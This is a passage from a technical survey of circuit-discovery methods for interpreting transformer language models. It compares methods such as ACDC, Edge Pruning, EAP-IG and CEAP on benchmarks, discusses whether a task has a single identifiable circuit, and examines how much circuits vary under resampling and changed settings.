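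A likely reason is that some edges in the compiled models carry the same value on both inputs, so patching cannot detect them. Conmy and colleagues had this problem with token positions, which stay the same when the tokens change. They had to randomise the position information in the corrupted inputs for ACDC to find any of the components that depend only on position. Replacing values with zero avoids the problem, since a value in use usually differs from zero. Edges outside a compiled circuit have no effect, so any positive threshold excludes them. This is rarely true in trained models, so perfect recovery here is weak evidence that a method will recover their circuits.

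The results also depended on the metric. When ACDC used each task's own metric instead of KL divergence, the area fell from 0.85 to 0.46 on Greater-Than and from 0.87 to 0.59 on IOI. Part of the difficulty on IOI is that ACDC misses the negative heads.

The false discovery rate can also be high when the area under the curve is large, because the edges outside the IOI circuit outnumber those in it by about 30 to one.

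### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, replaced the one-by-one search with optimisation. Each edge from component j to component i gets a number z between 0 and 1, and component i receives the sum over all upstream components of

z · yⱼ + (1 − z) · y′ⱼ,

where yⱼ is the clean output of component j and y′ⱼ its corrupted output. Gradient descent adjusts all these numbers together, rewarding predictions close to the full model's and pushing the number of edges down to a target. At the end, the method rounds each z to 0 or 1. An edge's fate therefore depends on which other edges remain, as in ACDC, but without a fixed order of removal.

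Bhaskar and colleagues found that Edge Pruning recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly when they patched with zeros. Conmy and colleagues had found the same for ACDC, so these two compiled models cannot be used to tell which method is better. The methods did differ on IOI prompts with 30 sentence patterns. With 200 examples and about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges kept, the circuits' KL divergence from the full model was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. Choosing between the two names at random would give a KL divergence of about 0.69.

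Edge Pruning also scales to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges. It found a circuit of 1,041 edges that evaluated logical expressions with 79% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. These comparisons measure how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, not whether it recovers the circuit the model uses. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that even a circuit with perfect faithfulness can misrepresent the model's computation.

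### Spurious and missing edges in planted circuits

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of their models by area under the ROC curve. ACDC did significantly better than plain EAP and two mask-based methods, but not significantly better than EAP-IG. They noticed that the models with planted circuits have very small gradients, which may explain why plain EAP did badly.

In 2026, Yin and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG with CircuitLasso, their regression method, on the same 16 models and the benchmark's IOI task. Their main measure is the structural Hamming distance, the number of edges that must be added or removed to correct the reported circuit. The average distance over all 17 tasks was 2.98 for EAP-IG, 3.16 for CircuitLasso and 3.61 for EAP. CircuitLasso was about three times as fast as EAP-IG.

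Yin and colleagues split the errors into spurious and missing edges for the 16 models without the IOI task. They call the results false-positive and false-negative rates, but the figures are average numbers of edges per model. The models have two to eight true edges each, 53 in total, so the averages can be converted to actual rates. The last two rows give these rates, calculated over the combined edges of all 16 models.

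| | EAP | EAP-IG | CircuitLasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious edges per model | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Missing edges per model | 2.23 | 1.65 | 1.90 |
| Missing edges as a share of all errors | 72% | 75% | 81% |
| Share of reported edges that are spurious | 44% | 25% | 24% |
| Share of true edges missed | 67% | 50% | 57% |

Even the better methods miss at least half of the true edges, and about a quarter of the edges they report are spurious. The number of spurious edges per model is low partly because the methods report only about two edges per model.

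Results also vary widely between models, which the averages don't show. All of CircuitLasso's spurious edges come from two models, and so do about four fifths of EAP-IG's. One of these models has three true edges, and every method missed all three and reported two spurious ones. On the other 14 models, about 6% of the edges EAP-IG reported were spurious.

The false discovery rate is normally an average over searches, in which a search that reports no edges counts as zero. Over the 16 models, this average is about 30% for EAP, 15% for EAP-IG and 11% for CircuitLasso. Yin and colleagues instead give a method a precision of zero when it reports no edges, which happened to CircuitLasso on three models. CircuitLasso therefore has a lower average precision (0.71) than EAP-IG (0.85), although the two methods' pooled shares of spurious edges are almost equal.

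Every method missed at least one edge in every model. In each of the nine models with two true edges, EAP-IG found one and reported no other edges. On 11 of the 16 models, no method's error count changed across three runs with different seeds and prompts. Sampling error therefore explains few of these mistakes, and neither more prompts nor a correction for multiple testing would remove most of them. A looser cut-off might recover some missing edges while adding more spurious ones.

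The IOI task was harder. The difference between the averages over 17 and 16 tasks implies about 16 wrong edges each for EAP-IG and CircuitLasso, and about 12 for EAP. EAP therefore made the fewest errors on IOI, the task closest to language, although it made the most on the small programs.

### Scoring circuits without an answer key

For ordinary language models, *MIB* measures behaviour instead of recovery. It defines the faithfulness of a circuit C as

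f = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(N) − m(∅) ),

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every edge patched. If the logit difference is 4 for the full model, 0 with everything patched and 3 for the circuit, then f is 0.75. The benchmark computes f for circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards, and summarises the curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

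CPR rewards circuits that outperform the model, for example by leaving out negative heads. CMD penalises any departure from the model's behaviour, so it suits researchers who want to explain the whole mechanism, including the parts that hurt performance.

Both scores depend mainly on large circuits, because the areas are measured on a linear scale of circuit size. Circuits with fewer than 1% of the edges carry only about 1% of the weight. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to 1% of the edges (about 325 in GPT-2 small) and everything from 2% onwards would have a CMD of about 0.015, which is lower than EAP-IG's 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small. A good CMD is therefore little evidence of how well a method finds circuits as small as ACDC's 68 edges for Greater-Than.

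*MIB* also includes one planted IOI model, on which it reports the area under the ROC curve for edges. Random scores give 0.44. The best method, a version of EAP-IG that blends activations, gets 0.81. The version that blends inputs performs best overall on CMD and CPR, but gets only 0.71 here, below plain EAP at 0.73. Patching every edge exactly gets 0.28, worse than random, although it has one of the best CMD scores on IOI in GPT-2 small. *MIB* suggests that this method may have done poorly because it used fewer examples or tested each edge independently. A single planted model cannot establish which method is most accurate, but it shows that a method can match behaviour well without finding the right edges.

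The results of the 2025 competition, reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, have the same limitation. Three teams entered eight methods. The best CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small was 2.43, from a combination of four methods, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. This means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits favoured the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model did, with both measured relative to the fully patched model.

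Another entry kept only edges whose scores had a consistent sign across resamples of the data. Its CMD was between 0.01 and 0.08 on eight of nine combinations of model and task, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 8B, where EAP-IG scored about 0.13. The organisers found no clear winner because the best method depended on the metric. The published results include no planted-model score for any of the new methods, so they do not show whether better behavioural scores came with fewer wrong edges.

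### Why the rates may not carry over to large models

Gupta and colleagues regard InterpBench as a worst-case test, reasoning that methods that fail on such simple models will not give accurate circuits for advanced ones. This is plausible for some sources of error, since each planted model does only one task and its components have no other functions that could affect the measurements.

The training procedure also rules out backups that the program does not contain. When a circuit component receives a value from another input, the network's output has to change as the program's does, so a backup that restored the original answer would be penalized. GPT-2 small has eight backup heads for IOI alone, and tests of single edges tend to miss such components. Miss rates in language models could therefore be higher than the 50% to 57% on planted circuits.

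The small gradients, however, may be a side effect of training networks to pass every swap test. If so, gradient methods may do better on ordinary models than on models with planted circuits, and the benchmark is not a worst case for them.

Model size also affects the number of spurious edges, because a larger model has more edges outside the circuit. *Query Circuits* (2025) counts 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model by current standards. Wrongly keeping 0.5% of the edges outside a circuit in that model would add about 1,900 spurious ones.

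Errors can also be harder to notice in larger models, because a circuit that lacks many necessary edges can look nearly complete. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that scoring unselected edges overstated accuracy, and that the overstatement grew with model size, from 22 percentage points at 70 million parameters to 85 at 1.4 billion.

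## Whether a model has only one circuit for a task

Counting spurious and missing edges requires one correct circuit to compare with. Planted models have one by design, but in an ordinary model several circuits may explain the behaviour equally well. Researchers can check this directly by testing every candidate circuit, but only in very small networks.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small multilayer perceptrons to compute logic gates and then enumerated the possible explanations of each one. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons and only 18 connections. They ran four searches:

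1. Run every possible subnetwork on its own, without the other neurons and connections. One that still computes XOR without error is a perfect circuit.
2. Go through the neurons of each perfect circuit layer by layer, and list every logic gate that fits each neuron's activations. A complete set of gates is an interpretation.
3. List the formulas that compute XOR from AND, OR and NOT, up to the depth of the network. There are 56.
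4. Look for neurons that could hold a formula's intermediate steps, and test each match with interchange interventions. These make the same swap in the network and the formula, as in the training of the InterpBench models, and compare the outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the two agree.

The XOR network has 85 perfect circuits, which have 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of 536 each. The last search covered only two formulas for this network. Both reached an accuracy of 1, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

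A second XOR network of the same size shows how one circuit can have so many interpretations. One of its circuits has 24, and a certain neuron computes NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) in half of them and NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0) in the other half. The neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lowest when both are 1, and in between otherwise, so a low cut-off between "off" and "on" makes it NAND and a high cut-off makes it NOR.

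The totals include some near-duplicates. Four of the 56 formulas fit the second network perfectly, in twelve ways altogether. Two of these formulas, ¬(A∧B) ∧ (A∨B) and ¬((A∧B) ∨ ¬(A∨B)), use the same neurons and are the same formula with both intermediate steps negated. Other fits differ not just in labeling; for example, either of two neurons can hold the step A∨B.

### Larger networks, minimal circuits and different training

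Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches with different gates, random seeds and network sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the team tested only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the components. They restricted the search because a network with five neurons per layer has 40 connections, which form about a trillion subsets.

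They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers, each three neurons wide. Adding all the earlier layers to any of these gives a circuit for the whole network. A network trained on realistic data can therefore also have many circuits for one task, although these circuits keep most of the network and so are not the sparse explanations researchers want.

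Requiring the smallest circuit did not leave a single explanation either. Changes to training had mixed effects:

| Change | Circuits and their interpretations | Algorithms and their mappings |
|---|---|---|
| Training one network on more gates at once | Fewer, up to four gates | Fewer, up to four gates |
| Training to a lower loss | Little change once the loss is below 0.1 | Slightly fewer algorithms at very low loss |
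| Adding noise to the inputs | Average number of circuits fell from 52 to 29, but total interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000 | No significant change |
| Showing some inputs more often than others | More circuits, with fewer interpretations each | No significant change |

Even untrained, random networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations. These explanations are not necessarily false, since the networks do compute the gate, but the ambiguity does not depend on training.

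The circuit counts are large partly because the test is easy to pass. XOR has only four possible inputs, and a circuit counts as perfect if its final outputs are correct. Interchange interventions also test what happens inside the network, and far fewer candidates pass them.

### When an explanation is identifiable

In the framework of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, an interpretability task is a distribution μ of queries, a class of allowed explanations and an error measure D. The risk of an explanation e is

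L(e) = E[ D( q(M), Sₑ(q) ) ], with q drawn from μ,

where q(M) is the model's true answer to query q and Sₑ(q) is the answer that e gives. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in the class has the lowest risk, ignoring any differences that the researcher has declared irrelevant in advance. Identifiability therefore depends on the task as well as the model, and the same network can have a unique explanation for one set of queries and several for another.

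The paper's minimal example is an OR gate like the one on which ACDC failed. Nodes A and B each copy the input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The possible circuits are {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty circuit. A circuit predicts the output with every node outside it set to 0, so intervening on an outside node does not change the circuit's prediction.

| Query | Model's output | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
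|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |

The usual test of circuit faithfulness corresponds to the first row. On that query alone, {A}, {B} and {A, B} all have a risk of zero, so the task is not identifiable. If all five queries are equally likely and X is 1 with probability 0.5, {A} and {B} each have a risk of 0.2, because each gives a wrong answer for one value of X on two of the five queries. Only {A, B} still has a risk of zero, so the task is identifiable.

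The added queries break the tie in favour of the larger circuit, but a researcher who wants the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour still has two equally good candidates.

An explanation is exact if it answers every query in the distribution correctly. Adding a query can rule out exact explanations but cannot create new ones. Removing a query rules out none and may make more explanations exact, so a researcher cannot make a task identifiable by testing explanations on fewer queries.

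This argument applies only to exact explanations. Suppose the class contains just {A} and {B}, and the queries are "no intervention" and "set A to 1". Then {A} is exact and is the unique best explanation. If we add the query "set B to 1", with the same weight as "set A to 1", neither explanation is exact and the two tie for the lowest risk. So when no allowed explanation is exact, as is usual for sparse circuits in language models, adding queries can replace a unique best explanation with a tie.

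### Underspecification and overdetermination

One reason several explanations can fit equally well is underspecification, where the evidence is too weak to choose between different accounts of the model. This mainly affects methods that predict something from activations without intervening, since many predictors can fit the same data. The neuron that can be read as either NAND or NOR is a similar case, because the two readings differ only in the choice of cut-off and nothing in the network is duplicated.

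In overdetermination, the redundancy is in the model itself, as with A and B. This mainly affects causal methods such as circuit discovery.

The two problems need different remedies. Restricting the class of explanations, for instance by fixing the cut-offs in advance, reduces underspecification. It does not help with overdetermination, because a rule that allows only one-node circuits would exclude the correct answer, {A, B}. Overdetermination calls for more queries, especially targeted interventions. The interventions that separate the candidates are obvious in the example, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes finding them as an open problem in large networks, where redundant pathways may be active only in some contexts.

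### Which neurons change an answer

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of small groups of neurons, because testing every circuit in a language model is impossible. (A group of twelve neurons has 4,096 subsets.) A demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire motivated the study. Removing 18 neurons changed a model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", but this did not show whether all 18 were necessary or whether removing others would have had the same effect.

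Yavuz used questions that need two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected twelve MLP neurons with large effects and patched in their values from the simpler question of who the main character is. The answer "flips" if the model then prefers the intermediate answer to the correct final answer.

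| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by the selected twelve neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by twelve random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neurons in the smallest subset that flips the answer | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each flip the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

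Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the logit difference between the right answer and the intermediate step. When the difference was below 4, 13 of 15 flipped questions had separate subsets that each worked, compared with 4 of 13 when it was higher. This finding is exploratory because Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen, and the two groups contain different questions.

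Much of the pattern may arise because the neurons' effects roughly add up. The sum of their individual effects accounts for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. If effects add, two non-overlapping subsets can each flip the answer only if the whole group's effect is about twice what a flip requires. The group's median effect was between 1.5 and 1.9 times the required amount, and a smaller effect is enough to flip the answer when the model is less confident.

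These subsets are also sufficient to change the answer, but that does not mean they are sufficient to produce it. Two subsets could each change the answer by disrupting the same mechanism at different points. Yavuz's results show that a group of neurons with a large effect need not be the only such group, but they do not show that the model has several ways of working out "Scar".

### Different circuits with the same function

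Bayat Makou and colleagues address that question more directly with 75 ACDC circuits extracted from five Pythia models. In the main task, copying, the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and should continue with D. They drew the words from four bands, from rare to very common, plus a control mixture, and extracted three circuits per condition from each model. Because the task is the same in every band, differences between circuits should reflect different mechanisms only if the model copies rare and common words differently.

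Circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.76 in the smallest model but only 0.37 in the largest, Pythia-1.4b. Circuits from the same band were only slightly more alike, at 0.79 and 0.39. The team then tested whether the structural differences mattered:

- They took the edges that all five conditions had in common and added the edges found only in one band. In Pythia-1.4b, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band.
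- Edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the fully shared edges and the complete circuits, except in the smallest model.
- Swapping internal states between prompts from different bands changed the answer as expected at least 94% of the time, again except in the smallest model. Swaps within a band did no better.

The last test is the weakest of the three because the swaps worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410m, where the internal state may already contain the answer regardless of how the model computed it.

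A method that cannot detect different mechanisms would also find none, so as a control the team trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pairing, depending on the first token. In six models, disabling attention heads impaired only copying and disabling MLPs impaired only recall, which confirmed that the mechanisms were separate. The circuits for copying and recall had a Jaccard index of 0.21, and adding edges specific to one did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

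A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement gave similar results, with 94% to 99% of the benefit carrying over to other bands.

The title *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is reasonable given the findings, but the paper acknowledges that they do not rule out several parallel mechanisms that all work for every band. It separates three possible sources of variation: an unstable search, several equally good subgraphs, and several independent pathways in the model. Its evidence supports the first two and is merely compatible with the third.

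### Two circuits that share 4% of their edges

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that language models contain several mechanisms for one task. They used gradient descent to find an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Each chooses the right name on every test prompt, even with all other edges set to zero. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is about twice what chance would give, though Chen and colleagues call it close to chance.

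Repeating the search produced 20 circuits, and 11 edges appeared in all of them. Twenty random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, so the circuits share a core. Those 11 edges alone reach more than 90% accuracy, and three of them alone reach 86.7%. The three form a chain from the input through the first MLP and head 7 of layer 10 to the output.

Chen and colleagues argue that even this core is not essential. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two reduces it to about 31%. They could not find a circuit without the three edges that had more than 80% accuracy on the whole task, but they did find such circuits when they searched separately for each of the two name orders. The IOI task may therefore combine two slightly different tasks.

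Whether a circuit is unique also depends on how strict a requirement it has to meet. With Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.06 when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. This fits the argument about queries, since the second requirement is stricter. The circuits in the second case were also larger, but not by enough for chance overlap to explain the difference.

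Chen and colleagues explain the low overlap mathematically. If many edges each add a small amount to the final decision, very many subsets can reach nearly the same total. Suppose ten components each add one point to the right answer and three points are enough. Then any three of them form a smallest circuit, so there are 120 such circuits, and some share no components. It would be misleading to count these as 120 separate mechanisms or to single out one as the circuit.

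Whether a task appears to have a single circuit also depends on the size of the circuit's parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components are similar across examples of a task but not specific to it, since removing one task's circuit harms unrelated tasks about as much as removing their own. It also reports that circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task but vary greatly from one example to the next.

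### Several descriptions or several mechanisms

Bayat Makou and colleagues note that only targeted removal of multiple circuits would provide evidence specifically for independent pathways. To test two circuits, C₁ and C₂, a researcher would start from the full model and remove the edges found only in C₁, then those found only in C₂, then both sets, leaving the shared edges in place throughout.

| What the model contains | Remove C₁'s own edges | Remove C₂'s own edges | Remove both |
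|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate mechanisms, each sufficient | Works | Works | Fails |
| One mechanism in the shared edges | Works | Works | Works |
| One mechanism that needs edges from both circuits | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Many small contributions that add up | Works if enough remain | Works if enough remain | Less likely to work |

The first pattern could also come from a backup that becomes active only after damage. A researcher could test for this by checking whether both circuits contribute while the model is intact. Chen and colleagues say that theirs do, which would distinguish them from the backup heads in the IOI circuit.

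Their own results include something close to the first two columns. Removing the first circuit from GPT-2 small reduced accuracy to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. Removing the second circuit had the same effect. These results are evidence against two independent mechanisms, since either should have kept working without the other. The evidence is not decisive, because each removal also took out the 96 edges the circuits share, and because the search favours circuits whose removal breaks the behaviour.

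The removed edges should also carry realistic values instead of zeros. In a separate experiment, Yavuz set twelve neurons in a smaller Qwen model to zero, which reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%. Replacing the neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals barely changed the preference. The neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, so setting them to zero removed a constant signal that the model relies on, not information about a particular city. A circuit found by setting everything else to zero may partly reflect the loss of such constant signals.

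### Replies from realism and simplicity

A realist would reply that a network implements one particular algorithm, whatever researchers can prove about it, and that finding several matching circuits only shows that the tests are too weak. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not dispute that a network implements one algorithm, but points out that recovering it requires evidence that singles it out, so realists need identifiability more than anyone. Realism is compatible with redundancy. In the two-node example, the true account is that A and B both carry the input and either is enough, and the added interventions recover that account.

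The opposite reply is that uniqueness does not matter if an explanation helps people predict or control the model. Méloux and colleagues consider this defensible if researchers state their practical goal. But {A} and {B} predict different outputs when someone intervenes on A, so people with that goal may still need to know about both candidates.

Others would choose the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several theories fit. This can fail, as the two-node example shows. Exchanging A and B leaves the model unchanged, so any measure of simplicity that does not depend on the nodes' names must give {A} and {B} the same score.

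Exact symmetry is rare in trained networks, so one circuit will often be slightly smaller than the rest. Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a different explanation. The smallest circuit may also solve the task differently from the full model. In the three-edge IOI circuit, head 7 of layer 10 receives no information about which positions to attend to, so it should attend equally to every earlier position. Wang and colleagues classified this head as one of the negative heads, which lower the score of the names they attend to. The wrong name appears twice in an IOI prompt and the right name once, so the head could favour the right name just by lowering the score of whichever name is more frequent. In the full model, the head does receive information about which positions to attend to, and it usually lowers the score of the right name.

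## How much circuits change when the data or settings change

When several circuits fit equally well, small changes to a search can decide which one it returns. The circuit can also change because the estimates are noisy or because different prompts use different parts of the model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues measured the total change from all these causes, using EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one instruction-tuned. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement, in which the model chooses between a singular and a plural verb.

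### Resampling the prompts

Méloux and colleagues mainly used the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate how much a result depends on the sample. They made 100 datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They then searched for a circuit with each dataset and calculated the Jaccard index for pairs of circuits. They did the same with newly generated datasets and with paraphrased prompts.

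| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
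| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The averages cover different rows. Over the five rows with all three results, they are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

Oddly, reusing old prompts changes the circuits more than generating new ones. On IOI, circuits from bootstrap datasets disagreed with Llama-3.2-1B's answers on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. Resampling alone could hardly cause such a gap. The prompts themselves may be part of the reason, because Méloux and colleagues took a fixed IOI dataset from one earlier paper and a prompt generator from another, so the two tests probably used different kinds of prompt.

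The circuits are also very small. The search starts with the 30 highest-scoring edges and adds more until a path connects the input to the output. This guarantees that the circuit is connected, but not that it reproduces the behaviour. The perfect overlap for GPT-2 small on agreement comes from a circuit with a single edge. In the Llama models, the bootstrap circuits for IOI and agreement disagreed with the full model on 66% to 80% of prompts, so much of the measured instability is in circuits that do not explain the behaviour.

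### What the overlap implies about errors

Suppose two circuits have k edges each and share s of them. Their Jaccard index is J = s / (2k − s), which gives

s / k = 2J / (1 + J).

For J = 0.56, this is 72%, so two circuits of 100 edges each would share 72 edges.

If there is one true circuit and both runs were looking for it, each of those 56 disputed edges is either missing from one run's circuit or spurious in the other's. The two runs therefore make at least 56 errors between them, an average of 28 each, or 28% of the circuit's size. In general, the minimum is

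(1 − J) / (1 + J).

This formula also works for circuits of unequal size if the errors are compared with the average size of the two. Only the 72% figure requires equal sizes. Applying the formula to an average Jaccard index slightly underestimates the result, because the formula is convex. The minimum under the bootstrap, calculated for each row of the table, averages 30% and ranges from zero for the one-edge circuit to 50% for Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama.

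The true error rate could be much higher than the bound, because the bound includes only errors on which the runs differ. A search that returned the same wrong circuit every time would have a Jaccard index of 1 and a bound of zero. However, if two edges are interchangeable, runs can differ on them without either being wrong. The bound also does not apply to runs with different settings or different kinds of prompt, since these may change which circuit is correct.

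### Why precise averages can give unstable circuits

Méloux and colleagues also measured how much each edge's effect varies between prompts in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation was about half the mean for exact patching and larger than the mean for EAP scores.

This does not make the average unstable, because its standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the standard error is 5% of the mean with 100 prompts and 0.5% with 10,000.

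The instability comes from the cut-off. Suppose the weakest edge in the circuit has a true effect of 0.0100 and the strongest edge left out has 0.0098. With 100 prompts and independent errors, their estimated order reverses in about 39% of samples. With 10,000 prompts, it reverses in about 0.2%. An edge with an effect of 0.05 stays in the circuit either way. Most of the changes are therefore among edges near the cut-off, although losing one of them can also disconnect others from the output.

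The bootstrap can exaggerate this turnover. A bootstrap average contains two errors, one from drawing the original sample and one from resampling it, so its variance around the true value is twice that of an average from a fresh sample of the same size. If an edge's true effect is two standard errors above a fixed cut-off, two fresh datasets would disagree about it roughly 4% of the time, while two bootstrap samples of one dataset would disagree 11% of the time. For an edge exactly at the cut-off, the bootstrap understates turnover. Fresh datasets disagree 50% of the time and bootstrap samples 33%, because the bootstrap samples share the original sample's error, which tends to put them on the same side of the cut-off.

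### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues then kept the prompts fixed and tried seven settings on the instruction-tuned Llama. The settings differed in the version of EAP, the method of combining scores across prompts, and the values that replaced the patched ones. For each task, they compared every circuit with the median of the seven. The lowest Jaccard index was 0.071 on IOI and 0.086 on Greater-Than.

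These values look extreme partly because the circuits have between 3 and 33 edges. The 0.071 comes from a nine-edge circuit that shares one edge with a six-edge median circuit. The 0.086 comes from comparing circuits of 10 and 28 edges, and that value could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

On IOI, all five settings that used corrupted values gave circuits that disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, although the circuits ranged from 3 to 12 edges. This figure changed only when the replacement values changed, which suggests that the circuits contributed little and that the score mostly measured the effect of patching everything else. Bayat Makou and colleagues had a similar problem with EAP-IG in models above 160 million parameters. EAP-IG circuits of the same size as their ACDC circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's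 accuracy, while the ACDC circuits recovered 79% to 99%. The researchers note that the highest-scoring edges do not necessarily connect to each other.

ACDC is sensitive to its settings too. Moving to the next threshold in the sweep changed the size of the circuits by a factor of about two to three. Even if the smaller circuit is inside the larger one, a twofold difference in size limits the Jaccard index to 0.5. The conclusions about function were much less sensitive, since the share of a benefit that carried over between kinds of input changed by at most 5.5 percentage points.

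Circuits found under different settings do leave out many of the same edges. Méloux and colleagues found 330 circuits in GPT-2 small under varying settings, and only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. By comparison, 330 random circuits with just 20 edges each would have included about 6,000 different edges. Of the 464 edges, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and only a few in over 80%.

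Greater stability is not always an improvement. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding noise to the token embeddings, very strong noise made the circuits more alike but worse at reproducing the model's behaviour.

### CEAP: a different way to add up gradients

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that part of the instability comes from how EAP-IG calculates its scores. Their alternative, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), changes one step:

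1. Move from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K equal steps, by blending their embeddings.
2. At each step k, record the edge's value aₖ and the gradient gₖ of the metric with respect to it.
3. Multiply each gradient by the change in the edge's value during that step, and add up the products.
4. Average the scores over prompts and select edges in the same way as EAP-IG.

For a single number carried by an edge, the two scores are

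EAP-IG: (a_K − a₀) · (g₀ + … + g_(K−1)) / K

CEAP: g₀ · (a₁ − a₀) + … + g_(K−1) · (a_K − a_(K−1)).

EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, even if the edge's value barely moves during some steps and jumps during others. Wu and colleagues construct an example in which this matters. The output is the sum of two branches, and the first branch behaves as follows:

| Part of the path | Change in the edge's value | Gradient | Change in the output |
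|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Middle third | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Last third | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

Patching this branch changes the output by 2/3, which is also its CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in value, 5/3, by the average gradient, 2/3, and gets 1.11. The second branch changes the output by 1, and both methods score it as 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks the branches in the wrong order.

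Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks branches correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches. A whole transformer is not such a sum, because later components transform what earlier ones add. CEAP's scores also describe a path through the intact model, and patching other edges changes that path. Accordingly, CEAP circuits were not consistently better than EAP-IG circuits at reproducing the model's behaviour.

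However, CEAP's circuits generally overlapped more than EAP-IG's, or about as much, across different sets of prompts. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B on the same three tasks. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and measured how much the resulting circuits overlapped at many sizes, separately for each sentence template. Both methods used 200 steps, so a finer approximation does not explain the difference.

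The theorem does not fully explain this result, because it concerns whether the ranking is right, and a method can produce the same wrong ranking on every sample. CEAP's scores may simply vary less between prompts.

### Different templates, different circuits

Wu and colleagues kept the templates separate because they found different circuits for different templates. They scored the edges for 1,000 individual prompts and compared the resulting circuits. For agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges.

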